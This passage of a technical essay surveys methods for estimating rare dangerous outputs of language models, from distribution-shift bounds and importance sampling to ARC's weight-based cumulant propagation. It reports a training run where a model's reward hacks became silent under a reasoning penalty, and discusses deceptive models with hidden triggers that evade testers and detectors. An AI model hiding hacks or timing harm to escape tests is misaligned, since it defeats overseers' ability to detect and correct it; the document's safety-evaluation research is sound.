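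This fits the hypothesis in the accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), that rewarding models for outcomes is the main cause of reward-seeking. But the four versions come from one run, so the effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. Differences in the variety or amount of training might explain the conflicting results, but the two studies alone can't show whether they do.

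### A penalty on written reasoning

If training spreads an unwanted trait, Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward of answers that show it. Training may then favour undetected forms of the same behaviour, because the grader can penalize only what it detects.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from its production models, in which optimization seems to have made a rare behaviour common. A penalty for taking shortcuts also applied, by accident, to the model's written reasoning. According to a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the course of training, while features of the solutions that go with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks the model carried out without mentioning them rose from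 11.2% to 36.4%.

These percentages are shares of all hacks. If the number of hacks rose by 26%, as the telltale features did, every 100 hacks at the start would have become 126 by the end. About 11 of the original 100 and 46 of the later 126 would have been silent, a roughly fourfold increase. Anyone who judged the run by the model's vocabulary would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half.

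The odds that a hack was silent rose by a factor of 4.5. In the tilting formula, a reward lead of only $1.5\beta$ for silent hacks over openly discussed ones would produce that change, so a large penalty would not have been needed. The formula describes the optimum, though, which a real run may not have reached.

In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests the penalty caused the decline. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite this experience as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

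### How far a change of inputs can raise a rare event

Now suppose the model stays fixed and the prompts change. Let $P$ be the distribution of prompts in testing, $Q$ the distribution in deployment, and $E$ the event that the model responds dangerously. The model responds to each prompt in the same way in both settings, so the divergence between testing and deployment equals the divergence between $P$ and $Q$.

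Write $p=P(E)$ and $q=Q(E)$. Sorting all outcomes into "dangerous" and "not dangerous" discards information, which can only reduce a KL divergence. Therefore

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)\ \ge\ q\ln\frac qp+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

The right-hand side equals

$$q\ln\frac1p+(1-q)\ln\frac1{1-p}-h(q),\qquad h(q)=-q\ln q-(1-q)\ln(1-q).$$

The middle term is never negative, and $h(q)$ is at most $\ln 2$. Dropping the first and replacing the second with its maximum leaves

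$$Q(E)\ \le\ \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln 2}{\ln\big(1/P(E)\big)} .$$

If a behaviour has a probability of one in a billion in testing, then for a shift of 5 nats the bound is $5.69/20.72$, or about 0.27. So a behaviour that testers would need around a billion prompts to see could occur in more than a quarter of real conversations. The bound is close to the worst case, since the inequality before the simplification allows 26.9%.

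Making the behaviour rarer in testing lowers the bound very little, because the bound depends on the base probability only through its logarithm. With a base probability of one in a trillion, the bound for the same shift is still 0.21. Lowering it to 0.01 would require a base probability of about $10^{-247}$.

Once the shift reaches $\ln(1/P(E))-\ln 2$ nats, the bound is 1 or more and no longer limits the behaviour's probability. For a one-in-a-billion behaviour, this threshold is about 20 nats. Long prompts can easily differ by this much, because the divergence of a text is the sum of the divergences of its successive words, each given the words before it. A shift of 0.05 nats per word adds up to 50 nats over 1,000 words, which makes the bound useless for any behaviour whose original probability was above about $10^{-22}$.

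The bound is also loose for very small shifts. With no shift, it gives 3.3% for a behaviour whose probability is still one in a billion. The unsimplified inequality is tighter, but it still allows a shift of 0.01 nats to raise the probability to about 0.08%.

### What a low base probability buys

To reach the worst case of 26.9% with 5 nats, deployment must make dangerous prompts about 270 million times as common as in testing and leave the relative frequencies of all other prompts unchanged. Most changes in a user population are very different. Suppose legal questions made up 1 in 148 test prompts, and a product for lawyers receives only those questions, in the same proportions as in testing. This is also a shift of 5 nats, but no prompt becomes more than 148 times as common. A behaviour that had a one-in-a-billion probability in testing therefore has a probability of at most 1.5 in ten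 million in deployment.

The useful quantity is therefore the largest factor $M$ by which any prompt becomes more common, which gives the much stronger limit

$$Q(E)\le M\,P(E).$$

The limit on how much more common a rare behaviour can become has the same form as the limit on how strongly training favours particular solutions in weight space. A KL divergence averages over prompts, so it can stay small even when a few prompts become many times more common.

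An attacker can produce such a shift. If a model behaves dangerously only when the prompt contains a certain string of seven letters, testers who type seven letters at random will hit the string about once in 8 billion attempts. Someone who knows the string can type it every time, which is a shift of nearly 23 nats and takes a second. A low base probability therefore offers no protection against people who know which prompts are dangerous, and it protects against people searching for those prompts only to the extent that the search is difficult.

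Concentrated shifts can also happen by accident. In Vaid's experiments, one accepted cheat in a shared record raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86%. If one test prompt in a million included such a cheat, the measured rate would be about 9%. A company that deployed the model in teams, where such records might be common, could see rates near 86%.

If training changes the model and the prompts also change, the total divergence is the divergence between the old and new prompts plus the average divergence between the old and new models' answers. That average is taken over the new prompts, so a developer who measured it on the old prompts may underestimate it.

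Under the stronger limit, the factors from optimization and from the change of inputs multiply. With rewards between 0 and 1, the optimum of the penalized reward makes no answer more than $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely, or about 22,000 times at $\beta=0.1$. If no prompt becomes more than 1,000 times as common, a dangerous response can become at most 22 million times as likely overall. To guarantee an expected number of cases below one a year at a billion queries a day, the base probability would then have to be below about $10^{-19}$.

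## Can sampling methods measure very rare outputs of a language model?

To confirm that a behaviour's probability is below $10^{-19}$, a developer would need a way to measure probabilities that small. For language models, researchers have so far checked their measurements only down to about $10^{-9}$. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) defines low probability estimation as the task of estimating how often a model's output has a given yes-or-no property, over a precisely specified distribution of inputs, when the property is too rare to appear in a feasible number of random samples.

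Plain sampling runs the model $N$ times and reports the share of runs that show the behaviour. If the behaviour has probability $p$, the relative error of this share is about $1/\sqrt{Np}$. Reducing the error to 10% therefore takes about $100/p$ runs, or 100 billion when $p = 10^{-9}$. When $p$ is far below $1/N$, the estimate is nearly always zero, so sampling can't distinguish a probability of $10^{-10}$ from one of $10^{-20}$. For example, with 65,536 runs and a probability of $10^{-8}$, 99.93% of estimates are zero and the rest are at least 1,500 times too high.

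### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws from a different distribution, called the proposal, in which the event is common, and then corrects for the change. Let $P$ be the original distribution, $Q$ the proposal and $E$ the event, with $p=P(E)$. From $n$ samples $x_i$ drawn from $Q$, the estimate is

$$\hat p=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\,\mathbf 1_E(x_i),$$

where $\mathbf 1_E$ is 1 if the event occurs and 0 otherwise. Each ratio $P/Q$ is a weight that cancels the proposal's preference for that sample. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions is exactly right, because

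$$\sum_{x\in E}Q(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}=\sum_{x\in E}P(x)=p .$$

This only requires that $Q$ can produce every outcome in $E$ that $P$ can.

In the product of 100 factors, the probability that at least 90 are threes is about $1.5\times10^{-17}$. Under the tilted distribution, where each factor is a three 90% of the time, this happens in 58% of samples. A thousand tilted samples are enough to estimate the original probability with a relative error of about 7%, while plain sampling would need around $10^{19}$ for the same accuracy.

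The ideal proposal is the original distribution restricted to the event, $Q^*(x)=P(x)/p$ for $x$ in $E$. Every weight then equals $p$, so a single sample gives the exact answer. But this formula contains the unknown $p$, and drawing from $Q^*$ would require already having representative examples of the event.

Real proposals fall short of the ideal in two ways, which Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate in a formula for the relative variance:

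$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)}{p^2}=\frac1n\left[\frac{1-r}{r}+\frac{\chi^2}{r}\right].$$

Here $r$ is the probability of the event under the proposal, and $\chi^2$ measures how far the proposal distorts the relative frequencies of the different ways the event can happen. A developer can easily see whether $r$ is large, but the distortion is much harder to measure because the largest contributions to $\chi^2$ come from outcomes that the proposal almost never produces.

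Suppose a failure with probability $10^{-8}$ can happen by two routes, and the first accounts for a tenth of cases. The proposal distribution makes the first route common but produces the second only once in a million samples. With 1,000 samples per estimate, 99.9% of estimates will miss the second route and come out close to $10^{-9}$, ten times too low. About one in a thousand will include the second route and come out at around $9\times10^{-6}$, roughly 900 times too high. The estimates are correct on average, but a developer who makes only one will almost certainly get an underestimate that looks reliable, because repeating it would usually give the same wrong answer.

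### Multilevel splitting

Splitting divides one very rare event into a series of moderately rare ones. It needs a score $S$ that rises as a sample gets closer to the event, and a ladder of levels $L_1<L_2<\dots<L_K$, the last of which defines the event. As *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) sets out,

$$\Pr(S>L_K)=\Pr(S>L_1)\prod_{k=2}^{K}\Pr(S>L_k\mid S>L_{k-1}).$$

The adaptive version chooses the levels as it goes:

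1. Draw a population of samples from the original distribution and score them.
2. Set the next level so that a fixed share, such as the top 10%, lies above it.
3. Discard the rest and copy the survivors until the population is back to full size.
4. Change the copies at random, rejecting any change that takes one below the level, so that they spread out.
5. Repeat until the level reaches the event, then multiply the shares that survived.

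If 10% of samples survive each round, nine rounds reach a probability of $10^{-9}$. With 1,000 samples per round, the relative error would be about 28% if the copies of surviving samples became fully independent. Plain sampling needs 12 billion samples for the same precision.

Splitting can also miss a way of failing that looks harmless until the last moment, because its early stages get low scores and the first few rounds discard them.

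Both methods are older than language models, and researchers had already applied them to other AI systems. Webb and colleagues used splitting on image classifiers in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018), and Uesato and colleagues studied rare failures of simulated driving systems the same year. Text is harder to work with because a program can't change it by small, continuous amounts, as it can an image.

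### Rare tokens in small transformers

Wu and Hilton tested four methods on small transformers with one, two and four layers. These networks scored each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and always output the highest-scoring one, so all of the randomness was in the inputs. Wu and Hilton defined eight input distributions, such as hexadecimal strings and random English words, and drew each token independently or nearly so.

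They ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs from each distribution to measure how often it produced each token. For nearly every combination of model and distribution, they picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. They then limited each method to about 65,000 runs, so plain sampling would usually miss even the most common targets.

Two of the methods search for inputs that produce the target, using importance sampling with exponentially tilted proposals. The first tilts each position in the input separately, favouring tokens that tend to raise the target's score. Because it treats positions separately, it can't represent combinations of tokens, such as when the target appears only if the last two input tokens match. The second tilts whole inputs by the target's score and explores them with a random walk that changes one token at a time.

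The other two methods extrapolate from activations, the numbers a network computes internally, so they don't need to find an input that produces the target. One fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score. The other splits the activations just before the output into two parts, one along a carefully chosen direction and one containing everything else. If the parts are independent, the method can combine the first part from any run with the second part from any other, so 65,536 runs yield about 4.3 billion synthetic cases. When both parts matter equally, estimating a probability $p$ takes only about $1/\sqrt p$ runs, or 10,000 for $p = 10^{-8}$.

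Wu and Hilton measured errors with the Itakura–Saito loss,

$$\frac{p}{\hat p}-\ln\frac{p}{\hat p}-1,$$

which depends only on the ratio between truth and estimate. An estimate ten times too low costs 6.7, and one ten times too high costs 1.4. Averaged over models and distributions, the random walk scored 1.56, the position-by-position search 1.66, recombined activations 1.98 and the bell curve 2.45. The best constant guess, which stands in for plain sampling, scored 2.57. The position-by-position search did best on the one-layer model, and the random walk did best on the larger two.

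The search methods often returned estimates of zero, for which this loss is infinite, so Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's estimates with a fitted curve before scoring them. They fitted the curves using the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't know.

Search also has a limit in principle, since it can't work where examples are infeasible to find. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can find an input with a specified hash, yet anyone can estimate the probability of that hash by treating the output as random. This is one reason they remain interested in methods that don't search, even though search won their comparison. (Researchers have also tried to calculate such probabilities from a network's weights without any sampling.)

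### Splitting in activation space

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison without the fitted curves. They replaced the loss with

$$B(p,\hat p)=\int_{p}^{\hat p}\frac{t-p}{(t+\varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\,dt ,$$

and weighted each target so that errors on rare and common targets count about equally. The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the loss finite when an estimate is zero. The exponent $\alpha$ sets the relative cost of errors in the two directions. At 1.5, an estimate ten times too low costs about as much as one ten times too high, and larger values make underestimates costlier. With $\alpha=2$ and $\varepsilon=0$, the formula is the Itakura–Saito loss. For audits of catastrophic risk, Parulekar and Liu suggest an $\alpha$ between 3 and 6.

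They also added a new method that applies multilevel splitting to activations instead of text. Activations vary continuously, so small random changes are possible. The score is the target token's lead over the best competing token, and the event occurs when this lead reaches zero. The method moves a population of 2,000 activation vectors towards this point, through a distribution fitted to the activations of 65,536 ordinary inputs.

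The table shows each method's average loss over the three models and eight distributions. The columns use different scales, so only the order of the methods within each column is meaningful.

| Method | Wu and Hilton, after the fit | Parulekar and Liu, $\alpha=1.5$ | Parulekar and Liu, $\alpha=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-walk search | 1.56 | 430 | 292,000 |
| Position-by-position search | 1.66 | 458 | 320,000 |
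| Recombined activations | 1.98 | 56 | 960 |
| Splitting in activation space | not tested | 32 | 8,600 |

Without the fit, the two search methods rank last because they often return zero for the rarest targets. How far behind they fall depends on $\varepsilon$, which sets the penalty for returning zero. Splitting has the lowest symmetric loss overall, although it is nearly tied with recombining activations on the two-layer model. Recombining activations has the lowest loss when the loss penalizes underestimates more than overestimates, because it tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest targets.

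The overestimates come from treating uncorrelated parts as independent. For example, suppose $a$ and $b$ are the coordinates of a random point on a circle of radius 1. They are uncorrelated, but they can't both be large, and $a+b$ never exceeds 1.42. If we add the $a$ of one point to the $b$ of another, the sum exceeds 1.5 about 8.5% of the time, even though this is impossible for a single point. Parts that tend to be large together would cause underestimates, but overestimates dominated in these experiments.

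Splitting depends on a similar assumption, because it estimates a probability under the fitted distribution rather than the real one. Parulekar and Liu checked how much the choice of distribution matters on 12 difficult targets for hexadecimal strings. With the heavy-tailed distribution they normally use, 8% of the estimates were at least 1,000 times too low, compared with 92% with a Gaussian distribution.

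Repeating an estimate would not reveal these errors. Parulekar and Liu ran both activation methods five times on each of 264 targets. Runs on the same target typically agreed to within about 25%, but the errors varied between targets by factors of roughly 4 to more than 1,000. On a logarithmic scale, differences between runs accounted for at most 1.2% of the total variance in the errors.

The true probabilities of the rarest outputs are also uncertain. An output with probability $10^{-9}$ appears only about four times in 4.3 billion samples, which gives a relative error of 48%. After Parulekar and Liu removed the least reliable targets, splitting no longer had the lower symmetric loss on every model, though it kept its advantage when they gave the rarest remaining targets more weight. Splitting is also slow, taking about 400 seconds per target on the two-layer model, compared with 1.3 seconds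 for recombining activations.

### Asking the same question 10,000 times

The experiments so far vary the input, but the model chooses its output deterministically. When a model samples its answers at random, a user who repeats a question may eventually get a dangerous answer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured this risk in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, using 313 harmful requests that used no tricks to get around a model's safety training. For each request, they generated one answer by always choosing the most probable token, then sampled 10,000 answers at random. A second AI model judged whether each answer was harmful.

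| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The figure of 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B is compatible with a very low chance that any single answer is harmful. If each attempt at a request has a one in 10,000 chance of drawing a harmful answer, 10,000 attempts have a 63% chance of drawing at least one.

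By the same arithmetic, a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would produce at least one false alarm for 63% of requests. The results for Olmo-3-7B suggest that the judge is better than this. Even if every flag for that model were a false alarm, and all requests were equally prone to false alarms, the rate would be about 2 in 100,000. But the rate could be higher for other models, because their answers differ.

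Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to avoid sampling 10,000 answers every time. They sampled from a modified version of the target model that gives harmful answers more often but otherwise stays close to the original. They chose this version from several candidates using a tenth of the requests. The estimates generally matched those from 10,000 plain samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer. For example, 500 samples from the modified model were enough to estimate a probability of around $10^{-4}$, whereas 500 plain samples would contain no harmful answer 95% of the time.

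This comparison left out requests for which plain sampling found no harmful answers, so it doesn't test the method on the rarest cases. Some of the estimates are far smaller than any that 10,000 samples could check. One request to Phi-4 has an estimated probability of $5\times10^{-12}$. Among 25 ordinary rewordings of the same request, the most dangerous has an estimated probability of 0.0015, which is 300 million times higher. A very low estimate for one wording therefore says little about users who ask the same thing in their own words. (Extrapolating from tested requests to unseen ones is a separate problem.)

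### Other routes to rare answers

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies splitting to partly written answers, which avoids the need for a proposal distribution. At several points during writing, the method sorts the drafts into groups. It copies drafts in sparse groups, which may lead to the rare event, and removes some from crowded groups. Each draft has a weight, and the method keeps each group's total weight the same, so the estimate is unbiased however the drafts are grouped.

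The grouping still determines whether the method is worth using. Liu and colleagues estimated the chance of a toxic continuation from a small story-writing model, about $1.2\times10^{-5}$. The best grouping, which used the model's activations early on and a toxicity score later, was about twice as efficient as plain sampling. Random grouping was more than five times less efficient. Small differences in accuracy between methods mean little, because the reference value came from about a million plain samples that included only about 13 toxic stories.

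Their most useful result came from changing the definition of harm. For another story, they lowered the toxicity score that counts as harmful, which made the event about 6.6 times as common, and made new estimates from the samples they already had. Two methods with proposals aimed at the original event, including a version of Angell and colleagues' method, gave estimates about 60% too low because the proposals rarely produced the milder answers that now counted as harmful. Most versions of splitting stayed within about 2%.

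For much rarer events, Yang and colleagues train a proposal by adjusting a copy of the model's weights. A second signal guides the training, so the method doesn't need examples of the event in advance. They tested it on models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, using more than 300 events whose probabilities they could establish independently, some as rare as $10^{-9}$. The easiest setting to verify was whether an answer contains certain tokens. There, for probabilities below $10^{-7}$, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the training.

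The estimates were still rough. With 128 samples each, 95% of estimates for the rarest events on the smaller model were within a factor of about 16 of the truth, averaged over events. In the same paper's tests, a competing method from Dorman and colleagues' *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) found no cases of events with probabilities below about $10^{-5}$. That method takes a random walk over complete answers, using an exponentially tilted distribution, and small changes to an answer seldom lead from one isolated group of rare answers to another.

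### Which errors matter for which decision

A developer deciding whether a model is safe enough to release should worry most about underestimates, but Markov's inequality only limits overestimates. An unbiased importance sampling estimate can't be negative, so it exceeds 20 times the true probability at most 5% of the time. Dividing the estimate by 20 gives a lower bound on the true probability with 95% confidence, no matter how poor the proposal distribution is. There is no matching upper bound, because the proposal might have missed the most likely route to failure, so importance sampling can show that a model is too dangerous to release but not that it is safe enough.

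The extreme case is a model with a hidden trigger, such as a seven-letter string. A search that never finds the string gives an estimate of zero. Extrapolating from activations doesn't require finding the string, but the activations on ordinary inputs may contain no trace of the behaviour.

Missed routes are also a problem when a developer compares a model before and after safety training, because the resulting error cancels out only if it is consistent. If training removed the failures that the proposal can find and left the others, the estimate would fall sharply while most of the risk remained. Wu and Hilton note that training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate essentially amounts to adversarial training, which feeds known failures back to the model. After such training, the estimate is a poor measure of whether the training worked, so the developer needs to search again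 with a different proposal.

When reviewers screen thousands of prompts to choose which to examine closely, an overestimate wastes their time, but an underestimate may mean they never check the prompt again. Recombining activations is fast and tends to overestimate, so it would suit a first pass if it worked on large models. Parulekar and Liu tested it only on networks with up to four layers and on single tokens, which a developer could filter out.

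The judge's errors matter most when harm is rarer than false alarms. If harmful answers have a probability of $10^{-8}$ and the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 100,000, even a perfect estimate of how often it flags answers will be about 1,000 times the true probability of harm. More samples won't fix this, but people can read the flagged answers, and a good proposal distribution produces plenty of them. Harmful answers that the judge misses are more dangerous. Missing half of them at random only halves the estimate, but if the judge misses a whole category, the estimate leaves that category out, and reading the flagged answers won't reveal it.

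For failures that must never happen even once, the main problem is that we have nothing to check an estimate against. Seeing 100 cases of a behaviour with a probability of $10^{-12}$ would take about $10^{14}$ plain samples. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing events with known probabilities, but answers that contain certain tokens are much easier to define and search for than cases where an agent is about to do something catastrophic.

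## Can rare-event probabilities be computed from a network's weights?

Importance sampling cannot estimate the probability of a failure that none of its samples reach. Adversarial training has the same weakness. A red team searches for inputs that make a model misbehave, and developers train the model on those inputs until the misbehaviour stops. If a failure is so rare that the red team never finds an example, the developers cannot train the model against it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is trying to calculate the probability of such a failure from the model's weights, without first finding an input that causes it.

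### An estimate without a bad input

ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* makes the case with an imaginary engineering assistant $M$, which reads a project description $x$ and suggests an action $M(x)$. A second program, the catastrophe detector $C$, outputs 1 if the action would cause large-scale harm and 0 otherwise. The goal is to estimate

$$\Pr_{x\sim D}\big[C(M(x))=1\big],$$

where $D$ is a specified distribution of inputs. ARC suggests treating the red team itself as such a distribution. Each of its attempts has some chance of producing a catastrophic input, even if that chance is far too small for the team ever to succeed.

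Suppose that $C$ converts each action into a list of numbers and flags it only if it is too large in 20 particular directions at once. By studying $M$, researchers might find an internal feature that makes the action large in each direction. If each feature is active on 1% of inputs, and the features are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is

$$\Big(\frac{1}{100}\Big)^{20}=10^{-40}.$$

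Nobody could observe an event this rare, but 10,000 ordinary inputs are enough to measure a feature's 1% rate with a relative error of about 10%. Even if all 20 measured rates were 10% too high, their product would be too high by a factor of less than seven.

Wrongly assuming independence can cause a far larger error. If one unusual kind of input activates all 20 features, the true probability could be as high as 1%, which is $10^{38}$ times the estimate. Researchers therefore need to know how often each feature is active and what could activate them all together.

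*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives a more concrete example. A model infers the current year from each input and behaves normally unless it infers that the year is 2032. A red team could write fake newspaper articles from 2032, but a capable model might detect details that don't fit, such as an implausible president. If the team could estimate the probability of harmful behaviour from the weights, it could randomize these details instead of getting them right, so that a tiny fraction of the articles would pass as real. Researchers might then find three neurons that each activate when one detail fits, and see that the harmful behaviour follows when all three are active. They could then estimate the behaviour's probability and train the model to lower it, even though nobody had produced a convincing article.

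### Can an estimate expose a deceptive model?

Hilton's model is an example of deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can cause harm later. ARC argues that even a crude estimate of a model's catastrophe rate could detect this. A deceptive model has to judge whether an opportunity to cause harm is real or a test, and it will occasionally be wrong. A benign model could only cause a catastrophe by accident, which ARC considers much less likely because catastrophic actions are complex. Suppose a deceptive model mistakes a test for a real opportunity once in a trillion inputs, and a benign model has a catastrophe rate of $10^{-40}$. We could still tell the two apart if our estimates were wrong by a factor of a billion in either direction.

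The argument depends on a good catastrophe detector, which nobody knows how to build. ARC's default plan is to use a weaker AI system that people trust. It would have more time than $M$, could question $M$ about each part of a suggested action, could run experiments, and could flag anything it didn't understand. ARC describes two ways in which this might fail:

- There may be harmful actions that the detector has no chance of recognizing. If $M$ knows which ones they are, it can restrict itself to those, and its mistakes will never register.
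- The detector may flag harmless actions more often than a deceptive model makes mistakes. Benign and deceptive models would then have similar estimates.

In the example above, the detector could wrongly flag at most about one harmless action in a trillion. The best result for the AI judge in the study by Angell and colleagues showed only that its false alarm rate for one model was at most about 2 in 100,000.

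ARC has not made better detectors a priority, because it thinks estimation is the more likely of the two problems to be unsolvable. Its main idea for improving detectors is mechanistic anomaly detection, which would identify actions that look harmless for an unusual reason, such as the model having designed them to look harmless. But a researcher at ARC wrote in 2026 that nobody had managed to turn this idea into a precise conjecture.

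A deceptive model could also wait for a signal that testers can't reproduce. Suppose it causes harm only when the input's 256-bit cryptographic hash is all zeros. A random input meets this condition with probability $2^{-256}$, or about $10^{-77}$. The deceptive model would look far safer than a benign model with a harm rate of $10^{-40}$.

Hilton's answer is to change the input distribution. A tester can define the distribution of "inputs whose hash is all zeros" without being able to produce any such input, and an algorithm that works from the weights might be able to use that definition. The tester would still have to think of the condition, though. ARC hopes that estimates can eventually draw on all the information the model contains about the inputs it will encounter, but has no method for this.

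### Cumulant propagation

ARC's best-developed method applies to a much simpler problem. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) calculates the average output of a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with standard Gaussian inputs at the start of training, when its weights are still random. Each layer of an MLP multiplies a list of $n$ numbers by a matrix of weights $W$ and then applies an activation function $\phi$ to each result, where $n$ is the width of the network.

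The method never runs the network on an input. It describes the activity in each layer by its cumulants instead. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances. Those of third and higher order are zero for a Gaussian distribution, so they measure how far the activity departs from one. The calculation tracks cumulants up to some maximum order $K$:

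1. Start with the cumulants of the input. All the means are 0, the covariance matrix is the identity, and all higher cumulants are 0.
2. Multiply by the weights. The means $\mu$ become $W\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ becomes $W\Sigma W^{\top}$. A cumulant of order $k$ needs $k$ copies of $W$. The rule for this step is exact.
3. Apply the activation function. To do so, write it as a Hermite expansion, a sum of polynomials suited to Gaussian variables:

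$$\phi(z)=\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\frac{\hat\phi_k\,\sigma^k}{k!}\,\mathrm{He}_k\!\Big(\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}\Big),\qquad \mathrm{He}_0(x)=1,\quad \mathrm{He}_1(x)=x,\quad \mathrm{He}_2(x)=x^2-1,\ \dots$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the neuron's input. A formula related to the cluster expansions of statistical physics then gives the new cumulants as a sum of products of the old cumulants and the coefficients $\hat\phi_k$.
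4. Drop the small terms in that sum and all cumulants above order $K$. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each hidden layer.
5. Multiply by the final weight matrix and return the means.

Step 3 is the difficult one. Take two neurons with the ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and suppose they receive standard Gaussian signals with correlation $\rho$. The covariance of their outputs is

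$$\frac{\rho}{4}+\frac{\rho^2}{4\pi}+\dots$$

Two different neurons in a random network of width 256 typically have a correlation of around $1/\sqrt{256}=1/16$, so the first term alone is off by only 2%. This error shrinks as the network gets wider. But the formula also has to give each neuron's variance, which is its covariance with itself. In that case $\rho=1$, and the first term gives 0.25 instead of the true value of 0.34, however wide the network is.

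Wu and colleagues therefore treat cumulants with repeated neurons separately, by also expanding powers of the activation function. For odd $K$, they keep one extra number that summarizes the next order. When they removed these two corrections, the error no longer fell as width increased.

### One network or all of them

Most theories of wide networks, including the large-deviation theorems for random networks, fix the input and average over random weights. Cumulant propagation instead fixes the weights of one particular network and averages over inputs. Physicists call this a quenched average because the weights stay fixed.

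The difference between the ensemble and a single network matters even when the networks have only one hidden layer. The random output weights are as likely to be negative as positive, so the average of any output over all networks is zero. But in a single network, the average of that output over inputs is typically around 0.8 above or below zero. A theory of the ensemble predicts zero for every network, so it doesn't help someone assess a particular one.

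The method's guarantee is still a typical-case result. Wu and colleagues prove that the method's squared error is small on average over random networks, so it could be much larger for a few networks. By Markov's inequality, at most 1% of networks can have a squared error more than 100 times the average.

### How much faster than sampling?

To reach a mean squared error of about $\varepsilon^2$, plain sampling needs around $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of the network, and each run takes about $n^2$ operations. The best version of cumulant propagation compares with this as follows:

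$$\text{sampling: } O\!\Big(\frac{n^2}{\varepsilon^2}\Big),\qquad \text{cumulant propagation: } O\!\Big(\frac{n}{\varepsilon^2}\Big).$$

It is therefore faster by a factor of $n$, the network's width. The proof assumes independent Gaussian weights, a polynomial activation function and a fixed number of layers. The target $\varepsilon^2$ must shrink at least as fast as $1/n^2$, but no faster than some power of $1/n$. The theorem leaves out constant factors, so we can't tell from it how wide a network must be before the method is faster.

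Wu and colleagues tested this on random ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256, using about 17 billion samples per network to establish the true averages. At width 256, with the same number of arithmetic operations as sampling, the results depended heavily on depth:

| Hidden layers | Error of the best versions compared with sampling |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 1,000 times lower |
| 4 | About 10 to 100 times lower |
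| 8 | Higher than sampling at the highest order tested, $K=4$ |

(Errors here are mean squared errors.) The method often takes longer than sampling in actual running time, because ARC has not optimized the code.

Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error is at most proportional to $(L/n)^K$, where $L$ is the number of hidden layers. If the error follows this formula, going from 2 to 8 hidden layers multiplies it by $4^K$, or 256 at $K=4$. Sampling error doesn't grow with depth in this way.

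Depth is therefore an unsolved problem even for random networks. In 2026, ARC announced a contest to find better algorithms, with at least $100,000 in prizes. The second phase, which closed in October, used networks of width 1,024 and depth 16, according to *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* by AIcrowd, the platform that hosted the contest. Adding higher-order cumulants improves the estimate at first but eventually makes it worse, according to AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording*, though ARC believes this matters mainly for very narrow networks.

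### Rare events in random networks

Wu and colleagues turned an average into a probability by replacing the last activation function with a threshold that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output is then the probability that the threshold's input exceeds 3. They used networks of width 256 with four hidden layers, including the threshold layer, and tracked cumulants up to order 3. This took about as much computation as running a network on $N=5{,}695$ samples.

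With that many samples, plain sampling is less accurate than always guessing zero when the probability is below $1/N$, or about 1 in 5,700. For probabilities 100 times lower, around 1 in 570,000, cumulant propagation had a relative error of less than 30%. Sampling with the same compute would have a relative error of about 1,000%, and reducing it to 30% would take around 1,100 times as many samples. Cumulant propagation remained more accurate than every other method in the comparison until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times below $1/N$, or roughly 2 in 100 million.

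It makes sense that the advantage eventually runs out, because low-order cumulants describe the centre of a distribution better than its tails. In the product of 100 factors, for example, the bell curve uses only the first two cumulants and overestimates the probability of 90 threes by a factor of about 120. Correcting for the fourth cumulant reduces the error to a factor of about four. Events further out in the tail depend more on the higher-order cumulants that the calculation drops.

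These results are the strongest evidence so far that a program can calculate tail probabilities from a network's weights with less computation than sampling requires. But they are for random networks, which have no learned behaviour, and the rare event, an output exceeding 3, has little in common with a catastrophe.

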